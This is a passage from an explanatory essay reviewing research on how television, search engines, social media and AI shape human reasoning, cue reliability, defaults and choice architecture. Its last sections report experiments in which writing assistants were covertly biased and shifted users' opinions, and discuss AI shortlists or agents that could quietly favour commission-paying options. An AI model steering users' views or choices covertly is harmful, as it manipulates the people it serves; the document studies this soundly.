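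Television does not always lower turnout. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) finds that public-service television could increase political participation in Norway. It uses the rollout of the 1960s and 1970s, when mountains and distance largely determined who got a signal first. Norwegians and Americans bought much the same sets, but Norway had a public broadcaster. The two countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the broadcaster explains the different effect on turnout.

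Italy also had a public broadcaster, which gained a commercial rival in the early 1980s when Silvio Berlusconi built up Mediaset. The network showed soap operas, cartoons, films and quiz shows, but no news until 1991. By 1985 it reached about half the population. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) calculated Mediaset's signal strength in every Italian municipality from the position and power of 1,710 transmitters. It then compared places that would have received similar signals over flat ground but had different reception because of hills.

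Berlusconi's party got about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, when he first ran for office, in places where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger. The effect lasted for five elections. It came almost entirely from people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the two age groups that watched most. The older group had grown attached to the channels and went on to watch their news, which favoured Berlusconi.

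The children were affected differently. In a 2012 survey of adult skills, those who had grown up with a stronger signal scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. They were also less interested in politics. Durante and colleagues suggest that light entertainment replaced reading and other more demanding activities, and that less skilled voters were more open to simple slogans. The first step is plausible, but their data don't record what the children gave up. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, with an estimated loss in numeracy of 15 points and a margin of error from about one point to about thirty.

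These results need not conflict with the American ones. When their parents were busy, American preschoolers in the 1950s often had no source of broad vocabulary and general knowledge other than television, whereas Italian children could already watch a public channel with educational programmes. The Italian group also included children already at school.

### Cable channels and search engines

When television had only a few channels, people who turned it on for entertainment often saw the news as well. Cable and the internet let them avoid it. Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* that people who liked news used the new supply to become better informed and more likely to vote, while people who preferred entertainment abandoned the news and became less informed and less likely to vote. Average knowledge and turnout hardly changed because the two shifts roughly cancelled out. The second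 group had depended on a lack of choice. Probably nobody would have listed that as a support for democratic judgment, and an analyst who looked only at averages would have missed its disappearance.

The internet also revived Socrates' worry about memory. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what became known as the Google effect. In one, people answered hard or easy trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions they were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they had already been thinking of looking up the answers. In another, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them.

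In 2018 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples. The colour-naming result was one of eight that did not replicate. The team did not repeat the experiment on saved and erased statements, but Schooler and Storm re-examined it in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable.

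People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to find again, much as they do with items on a shopping list. This finding is narrower and more useful than the popular idea that search engines ruin memory. How much the habit harms people depends on whether they can still find the information later and whether they needed to remember it to notice that something else was wrong.

### Social media

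Many people fear that social media misinforms its users and drives them into hostile political camps. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this by paying people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. Those who left became less polarised and said they felt better, but they also knew less about the news.

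Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a far larger version in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), with help from Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

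This time leaving had almost no effect on polarisation. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories circulating online, by 0.04 standard deviations, but that result did not meet the researchers' standard for significance. For comparison, college graduates scored more than half a standard deviation higher than other people on both measures.

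The loss of news knowledge is the finding most relevant to hidden dependencies. Facebook users spent only about one more minute a day on news apps, despite the time they had saved, and they reported getting less political information from television and online news outlets. Some had presumably been reading those outlets through links on Facebook. They had used the platform to keep up with friends, and had received much of their news there as a by-product.

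Other experiments from the same election left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that political attitudes did not change in this experiment, or in others that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources.

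A newer experiment gives reason to doubt that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinions. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

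Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Views on the war in Ukraine also shifted, but party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off, which is the likely reason their opinions persisted.

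The 24 per cent who had chosen the chronological feed may have been unusual, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the contrast. A small sample is unlikely to explain why switching off showed no effect, since that side of the experiment was about three times as large. The researchers did not test whether people's beliefs became less accurate, so the change of opinion does not prove that judgment got worse. But the experiment exposes a weakness in studies that take a technology away. If the technology's effects persist after it is removed, people who lose it will look just like people who keep it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never had an effect.

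An experiment on individuals also leaves their surroundings unchanged. Someone who gives up Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and reads newspapers that compete with it for attention. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that removing a platform altogether could have broader effects.

Studies of whole countries can capture more of those effects, but are worse at identifying causes. In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published a systematic review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy, most of which reported correlations. Wider use of digital media was associated with more political participation and news consumption, often in autocracies and young democracies. It was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. The review is compatible with the experiments on polarisation,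 because a small change over a few weeks could build up over ten years, but neither confirms the other.

### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

The broadest predictions about new media have done badly. Writing did not by itself make people think abstractly, early television did not lower the test scores of American preschoolers, and leaving Facebook before the 2020 election hardly changed how polarised people were. Claims that AI makes people stupid in general deserve similar suspicion. More specific predictions have done better, especially those that started from what people would stop doing. American voters lost local political news because they read fewer newspapers, and a careful observer in 1950 could have predicted this from how short television newscasts were. The decline of public question-and-answer sites may be a similar case today.

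Some losses were also avoidable. In England, readers could rely on print only after printers had guilds and learned societies, and Norway's experience suggests that a public broadcaster can make television politically useful. These cases give some reason for hope about AI, but they don't justify waiting, because such institutions took decades to build for print, and their founders often had other purposes.

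The biggest difference between AI and earlier media is that AI produces reasoning as well as carrying it. A newspaper reader in 1950 got facts and arguments from other people but still had to use them to decide how to vote. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for can get a comparison of the candidates, a weighing of the reasons and a conclusion all at once. Viewers had less to reason with when television displaced newspapers, but AI can do the reasoning for them. None of the studies of writing, print, television or social media measured what happens when people can hand over most of the steps of a judgment on almost any subject, so their reassuring results may not hold for AI.

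The effect could also be good. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back. A chatbot can answer the question, explain the step the reader missed and give the objection the author left out. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, this should help most where the reader would otherwise have had no explanation, and least where it replaces a good teacher.

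Chatbots also change how people find and correct errors. The astronomers Eisenstein describes could find an error because they all had the same printed page. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so only one person may ever see a given mistake. But a company that discovers a recurring mistake can change the model for all its users at once, which no printer could do with books already sold.

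Finally, the effects of AI may be harder to measure. Gentzkow could compare counties because some got television more than ten years before others, and Durante and colleagues could compare Italian towns because hills blocked the signal to some of them. An AI company can release a system in most of the world on the same day, which leaves few places without it for comparison.

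## Cues that track the truth and feedback that corrects mistakes

Like the early buyers of printed books, people today often rely on cues whose validity they can't check. Patients judge surgeons by their manner, and readers judge authors by how well they write and whether the details sound right. These habits work only while the cues stay valid, and people need some way to find out when they no longer are.

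### What a positive test result means

With a medical test, anyone can calculate how much a cue is worth. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about screening for breast cancer. In the problem, 1 per cent of women aged forty who take part in routine screening have the disease. A woman who has it has an 80 per cent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman who doesn't have it has a 9.6 per cent chance. The task is to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

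Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The chance is about 8 per cent. In an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70 and 80 per cent.

The problem gets much easier when it uses counts of people:

- Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
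- Of those 10, 8 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without cancer, about 95 also test positive.

So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 8 per cent. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies, because a doctor would collect them by seeing patients one after another. The calculation has fewer steps, and the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so nobody has to remember to allow for it.

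Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, and accepted an answer only if both the number and the student's reasoning were right. The students solved 16 per cent of the problems stated in percentages and 46 per cent of those stated in natural frequencies. In shorter versions that required less calculation, they solved 28 and 50 per cent respectively.

Later studies found the same advantage but much lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the published meta-analysis, an average of 4 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many participants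 had turned the counts back into probabilities, probably because school had taught them to calculate that way. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think the mind evolved to learn from counts, while others think counts make it easier to see which group is part of which. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review both accounts and point out that people can also learn to solve the problems in percentages. They see counts as a scaffold for beginners. All sides accept that the same person, given the same facts, can reason well or badly depending on how someone else has presented those facts.

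The mammogram also shows that a cue's validity depends on where a person meets it. Suppose a clinic sees only women whose doctors have already found something suspicious, and 300 out of 1,000 have cancer. If the test works as before, 240 of those 300 test positive, along with about 67 of the 700 healthy women. A positive result then means a 78 per cent chance of cancer, and the physicians who said 70 to 80 per cent would have been about right. A doctor who learned what a positive result means in this clinic and then moved to routine screening would overestimate the risk and alarm many healthy women.

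### Why repeated statements feel true

Some cues come from a person's own experience of reading or listening. One is fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information, which people tend to treat as a sign of truth. Repetition is the surest way to produce it. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements, such as that a beaver can fell more than 200 trees in a year. Later they judge a mixture of old and new statements and rate the old ones as more likely to be true, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

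The effect of repetition on belief can look stronger when people know almost nothing about the subject. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) showed 165 people statements too obscure for most of them to judge from knowledge, then put the statements into mock Instagram posts a few minutes later. The odds that a participant would call a statement true were about seven times higher if they had seen it before. Showing like counts did not weaken the effect.

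The evidence that easy-to-read text also seems truer is weaker. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read statements with high colour contrast faster than those with low contrast, but did not believe them more. A clean layout may therefore not make a false claim more convincing.

Trusting repeated statements may be a reasonable habit that people learn from surroundings where it works. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people treat fluency, the ease of processing a statement, as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, his participants judged fluent statements to be less true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* similarly concludes from a formal model that believing repeated statements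 makes people more accurate when a source is credible but sometimes wrong.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source gets such claims right 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim once, a listener should be 80 per cent sure of it. If the source checks again from scratch and says the same thing, the listener should be 94 per cent sure (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the source repeats itself without checking, the listener should still be only 80 per cent sure. If the source is right only 40 per cent of the time, a second independent statement should lower the listener's confidence from 40 to 31 per cent. The repeated claim feels about as familiar in each of these cases, so the listener can't use familiarity to tell which one applies.

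AI makes it easy to repeat a claim in different words, which hides that all the versions come from one source. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested this on 1,200 participants with false claims from two American disinformation campaigns. Some saw identical copies of a message, some saw ChatGPT's paraphrases of it, and a control group saw other posts. Compared with the control group, those who saw paraphrases thought the campaign's story had wider support, while those who saw identical copies did not reliably differ. But the paraphrase and identical-copy groups did not differ significantly from each other, and neither kind of repetition reliably made participants as a whole believe the claims. Most had disbelieved them from the start, so the experiment is weak evidence about claims on which people have no opinion yet.

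People can resist the effect of repetition if they think about accuracy early enough. Ye and colleagues conclude that the first encounter with a statement matters most, and that judging its truth then, or seeing a clear label, can reduce the later effect. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues found no effect of repetition when people concentrated on accuracy, whether they saw little advertising or a lot. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) report in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* that warnings also help.

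### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

People find out which cues to trust by using them and seeing what happens. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and complete, and wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. Tennis is a kind environment because players see at once where each ball lands. As an example of a wicked one, Hogarth described a physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him more confident in a worthless cue.

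Hiring is also a wicked learning environment, because a manager who rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done. If the manager wrongly believes that people with untidy letters make bad employees, and hires none of them, the manager will never see evidence against that belief.

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied the intuitive skill of firefighters. In 2009 they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to work out when each of them was right. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks generally don't meet the first. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an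 expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

AI can make cues unreliable for people who used to judge well by them. A recruiter with twenty successful years learned to judge applicants from letters they wrote themselves. That record is weak evidence of how well the recruiter can judge applicants from letters written by AI, although the recruiter may feel just as sure. AI can also disrupt the feedback that corrects mistakes. If a chatbot has tidied up a student's essay, the teacher who marks it may not find out which part of last week's lesson the student misunderstood, and may teach it the same way next year.

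### Checking the speaker

Listeners also judge claims by who makes them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Dan Sperber and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental habits for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

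Reputation gives speakers a reason to be careful. A plumber who tells a customer that the boiler needs replacing may lose work if a second plumber finds only a loose valve. Reputation has this effect when the customer knows who gave the advice, can eventually find out that it was wrong, and can tell other people. Strangers' reviews on shopping sites met these conditions poorly long before AI. With AI, one person can now also produce hundreds of reviews under different names and in different styles, none of which has an author with a reputation to lose.

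A company can lose customers if its chatbot is unreliable, so it has a strong reason to correct errors. But users can't easily judge a chatbot the way they judge people. A person who speaks precisely about tax law has usually studied it, whereas a chatbot can write just as precisely about subjects it often gets wrong. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add that a search engine returns documents whose sources users can compare, while a chatbot combines them into one fluent answer. They worry that users will accept plausible wording instead of evaluating the answer. Their argument is theoretical, and it is weaker for chatbots that link each claim to a source, which users can check.

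### When writing stops showing effort

Good writing used to take time, so readers could learn something about the writer from it. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly action can reveal a hidden quality. Suppose a tailored application is worth $5 to a freelance programmer because it improves the chance of getting the work. A capable programmer understands the job quickly and can write the application in $3 worth of time. A weaker one would need $8 worth, so doesn't send one. The employer can then infer ability from the tailoring, even if the text contains nothing useful. If AI cuts the cost to a few cents for both programmers, they both send tailored applications, and the employer can no longer use the tailoring to tell them apart.

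Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether this happened on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. They used internal records from the company covering about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications at prices between $30 and $250.

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. A proposal copied almost word for word from an earlier one scored zero. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from human readers' scores no more than the readers' scores differed from each other. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time each worker took between opening the job post and applying, using the website's click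 records.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average worker spent only a minute and a half on a proposal, but even this small effort was informative. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who sent better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring enough that a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26.

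In April 2023 the website added a tool that writes proposals with AI. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that workers had spent more time on scored lower. By the spring and summer of 2024, scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would do the job well. The time a worker had spent on a proposal still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it. The value of a better-tailored proposal had fallen from $26 to $15.

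This comparison is over time, with no similar website without AI as a control, and other things changed in that period. For instance, the average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and more of them came from newcomers. But the same workers' scores rose sharply just when the writing tool arrived, so AI is by far the most likely reason the proposals changed.

The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation in which Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals, so that employers saw only prices and workers' public records. Employers then hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Nobody has observed changes of that size on the website, where proposals still had some influence on hiring in 2024. Employers in the simulation lost nothing overall, because they paid lower wages. Most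 of the harm fell on workers, especially good ones who could no longer show that they were worth a higher price.

The employers seem to have turned to reputation instead. Before ChatGPT, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to a worker as a $28 price cut, and by 2024 it was worth as much as a $46 cut. This is sensible, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics in workers' public records account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for good newcomers to get a first job.

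The same problem can affect any cue that readers trust because it takes effort to produce. A detailed customer review used to suggest that its writer had used the product, and a long list of references used to suggest that somebody had read them. Losing such cues should matter most where readers have no other way to check, and less where they can ask for something that is still hard to fake, such as a live demonstration. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people judged writers to be more competent when AI had helped them, so some readers still respond to the old cue.

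### Better cues, and how fast people adapt

AI can also improve cues. It could turn the percentages in a medical leaflet into natural frequencies for anyone who asks, and the potential gain is large. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant, but 87 per cent could after learning to translate the percentages into natural frequencies. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants solved 6 per cent of problems stated in percentages, 42 per cent of those stated in natural frequencies, and 60 per cent when they saw the counts in a tree diagram.

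A chatbot could also just tell the patient that the answer is 8 per cent, which would be quicker and which many patients would prefer. If it gave her natural frequencies instead, it could still mistakenly use counts from routine screening, but she could more easily notice the mistake, because she knows her doctor sent her for the test because of a lump. With only the final number, she has no way to discover that it doesn't apply to her.

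Checking sources is another promising use of AI. Few readers have an hour to find out whether an article's references exist and support its claims, and an AI system can do much of that work in minutes. If such checks are accurate and common, a reference could become a better cue than it was before AI, because authors would expect someone to check it. AI could also make some wicked environments kinder. For example, it could record a manager's predictions about new employees and compare them with the results a year later, though it couldn't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

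The behaviour of employers on Freelancer.com is encouraging evidence that people can quickly stop trusting a bad cue. Among applications that employers considered before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 per cent. The figure began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10 per cent after the website introduced its own tool. Few employers can have learned this distrust from their own results, because the average employer posted fewer than two of the sampled jobs before ChatGPT and fewer than two after. More likely, they had heard about ChatGPT or noticed that the proposals had changed.

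Readers of news or health advice may adapt more slowly, because they spend less money on each judgment and often never find out that they were wrong. It is also unclear how far a lesson about one cue carries over to others. After Unkelbach's participants learned that statements in high-contrast colours tended to be false, they also became less inclined to believe repeated statements. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* later found no such transfer, and found that people had more trouble learning to distrust repetition than clear print. Someone who has learned to ignore polished prose may therefore still believe a false claim because they have read it repeatedly.

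## Defaults, order and the options people are shown

Even someone who can tell a good cue from a bad one has to choose from the options in front of them. Choice architecture is the arrangement of those options, including which comes first, which are missing and which is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It can affect people's judgment without their knowledge, as it did when passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment preferred the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings.

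### Why people keep the default

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. Some countries treat people as donors only if they sign up (an opt-in system), while others treat everyone as a donor unless they object (an opt-out system, or presumed consent). The behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. Some read that people there were not donors by default, and others that they were. Both groups could change their status with a click. A third group had no default and had to choose.

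With the opt-in default, 42 per cent agreed to be donors. With the opt-out default 82 per cent did, and with no default 79 per cent. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that people construct such decisions in response to the question, so the form of the question affects the answer. A default could do this in three ways:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes no work, while changing it may mean filling in a form or thinking about one's own death.
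- **Implied recommendation.** People may assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the best choice.
- **Reference point.** People treat the default as what they already have. They tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so giving it up seems costly.

Changing the default took only a click in this experiment, so physical effort can explain little of the 40-point gap. The experiment can't separate the other explanations, though the difference matters. If people read a default as a recommendation, they are using it as a cue, which is sensible when the person who set it is knowledgeable and well-meaning. An employee may benefit from accepting the default in a carefully chosen pension fund, but lose money by leaving an insurance box ticked on a travel website.

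The group that had to choose without a default provides a rough standard for judging the other two. The opt-out default produced nearly the same result, whereas the opt-in default shifted it by 37 percentage points. These were hypothetical choices by small groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Consent rates differed even more between real countries. Among the European countries that Johnson and Goldstein compared, the highest rate under opt-in was 27.5 per cent, in the Netherlands, despite a mass mailing of more than 12 million letters. The lowest under opt-out was 85.9 per cent, in Sweden. But the opt-out figures count everyone who never objected, including people who never thought about it. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised donations from 14.1 to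 16.4 per million people. Families can still object, and hospitals still need the staff to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) therefore describes presumed consent as one factor among many.

### How large the effects are

Governments and companies now deliberately use choice architecture to nudge people, which means changing their behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of such interventions and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. Techniques that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults (0.62 on average), had larger effects than those that provide information or, like reminders, help people carry out their intentions.

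Studies that find large effects are more likely to be published, which has probably inflated these averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for this bias, and the overall average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The corrected estimates were 0.00 for information, 0.01 for assistance and 0.12 for structure. The estimate for structure had a margin of error from 0 to 0.43, and the data were inconclusive about whether the true average was zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structure rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

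Another way around the problem is to use a set of trials that includes the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two teams that run nudge trials for American federal and local government. In 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The academic trials were far smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment compared with 10,006 in the government trials, so they could detect only large effects. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

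This comparison provides almost no evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis and the government teams could rarely make them. The 1.4 points therefore come from letters, emails and reminders.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that an average over such different interventions means little. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the true effects in the model Maier and colleagues used have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some nudges work well and others backfire. In one of the studies, for example, customers ate considerably more on days when a cafeteria served larger portions. Replication Index also estimates an average effect of 0.37 among the positive results, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because any widely scattered set of effects has a positive average once the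 negative ones are removed.

The case for defaults holds up better in this dispute than the case for most other techniques. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also criticises the original average but makes an exception for defaults. The published figure of 0.62 is probably still too high, and nobody can reliably predict the effect of a new default. Nudges also seem to work better when they point towards an option the person already favoured, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review.

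### How an assistant arranges a choice

An AI assistant can act as choice architecture at several stages of a decision, most simply by picking which options a person sees. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for a hotel, 40 hotels would be acceptable, and the chatbot names three. If it picked them at random, the best of the three would on average be about the tenth best of the 40. A traveller who looked at five random hotels without help would do better, finding about the seventh best on average. Few travellers have the patience to compare all 40, but a chatbot that did so competently could put the best one on its list. The traveller sees only three plausible hotels and can't tell a careful shortlist from a careless one, or from one that favours hotels that pay a commission.

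An assistant also writes first drafts, and a draft works much like a default. If a manager asks for a reply to an employee who wants a pay rise, and the draft politely refuses, the manager has to rewrite it to agree. The manager may also assume that people normally refuse such requests.

Someone has to decide what a choice is about before there are options to compare. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that when institutions adopt AI systems, the systems often determine this. A welfare agency's system may turn a family's need into a predicted cost, and a school's may turn merit into a score. People can then deliberate carefully about the number without asking whether it was the right thing to measure.

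Ji is most concerned with decisions such as choosing a career, where people are still working out what they want. A student who asks which degree leads to the highest salary, and gets a clear ranking, may never ask how much salary matters. Ji's argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often this happens. A friend or careers adviser can narrow a question in the same way, and a chatbot could widen it by asking the student what else they care about.

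AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice, can choose for the user. If an agent fills a shopping basket, the user only has to approve it. All three explanations of default effects apply: replacing an item takes effort, the agent's selection looks like a recommendation, and the full basket becomes the reference point. The organ donation results suggest that many users would keep what the agent picked, especially if they had no firm preference.

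Agents could also weaken defaults that other people have set. Many customers stay on an expensive electricity tariff because switching is tedious, and an agent could compare tariffs and fill in the forms in minutes. Companies would then profit less from customers' inertia. The agent's choice would become the customer's new default, so the benefit would depend on whose interests the agent served.

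### The System 0 proposal

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that AI increasingly functions as a System 0, a layer that filters and organises information before either of the others begins. One of their examples is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. Searchers used to look through websites and decide which were relevant, but the AI now does this before they start reading.

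In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people working on a problem could consult a chatbot about it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think such consultations are becoming a smaller part of AI's influence. People who ask a question know they have asked it and can compare the answer with their own, but they are less likely to wonder what a news feed or a summary left out.

The paper also introduces the term "cognitive colonization" for cases in which an AI system becomes part of how someone thinks while serving a company's goals. The person experiences the resulting judgments as their own, but would reject those goals on reflection. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe this as a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet isolated in experiments.

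They support the proposal with earlier findings. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, for example, people worked on a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI system and kept making its errors after they lost access to it. This fits the System 0 proposal, but ordinary learning could also explain it, since a student who learns from a faulty textbook also keeps making its mistakes without the book.

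Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues suggest testing the idea with withdrawal studies that also measure how much the drop in performance surprises people. But such a study couldn't show that the AI had its effect before deliberation began. People also do worse at arithmetic when they lose a calculator, even though they use it only after deciding what to calculate.

A better test would vary when people see the AI's output. Researchers could give everyone the same ten facts about a proposed road, along with an AI summary that emphasises three of them. Half the participants would read the summary before writing down what they wanted to know about the road, and the other half afterwards. If AI influences people mainly by reaching them before they deliberate, the summary should affect the first group's decisions more. The researchers could also tailor some summaries to their readers to find out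 whether personalisation strengthens the effect.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Experiments on autocomplete come fairly close to this test, because the suggestions appear while people are still working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. The assistant suggested a continuation about a second and a half after a writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word.

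*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that praised social media, and others had one that criticised it. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues compare the effect to that of a default, because the assistant made one view easier to express than the other. The question has no agreed answer, but the two groups were steered towards opposite views, so they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

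The larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues was the pair of autocomplete experiments in which most of the 2,582 participants didn't notice the tool's bias (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who got autocomplete suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without the assistant. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

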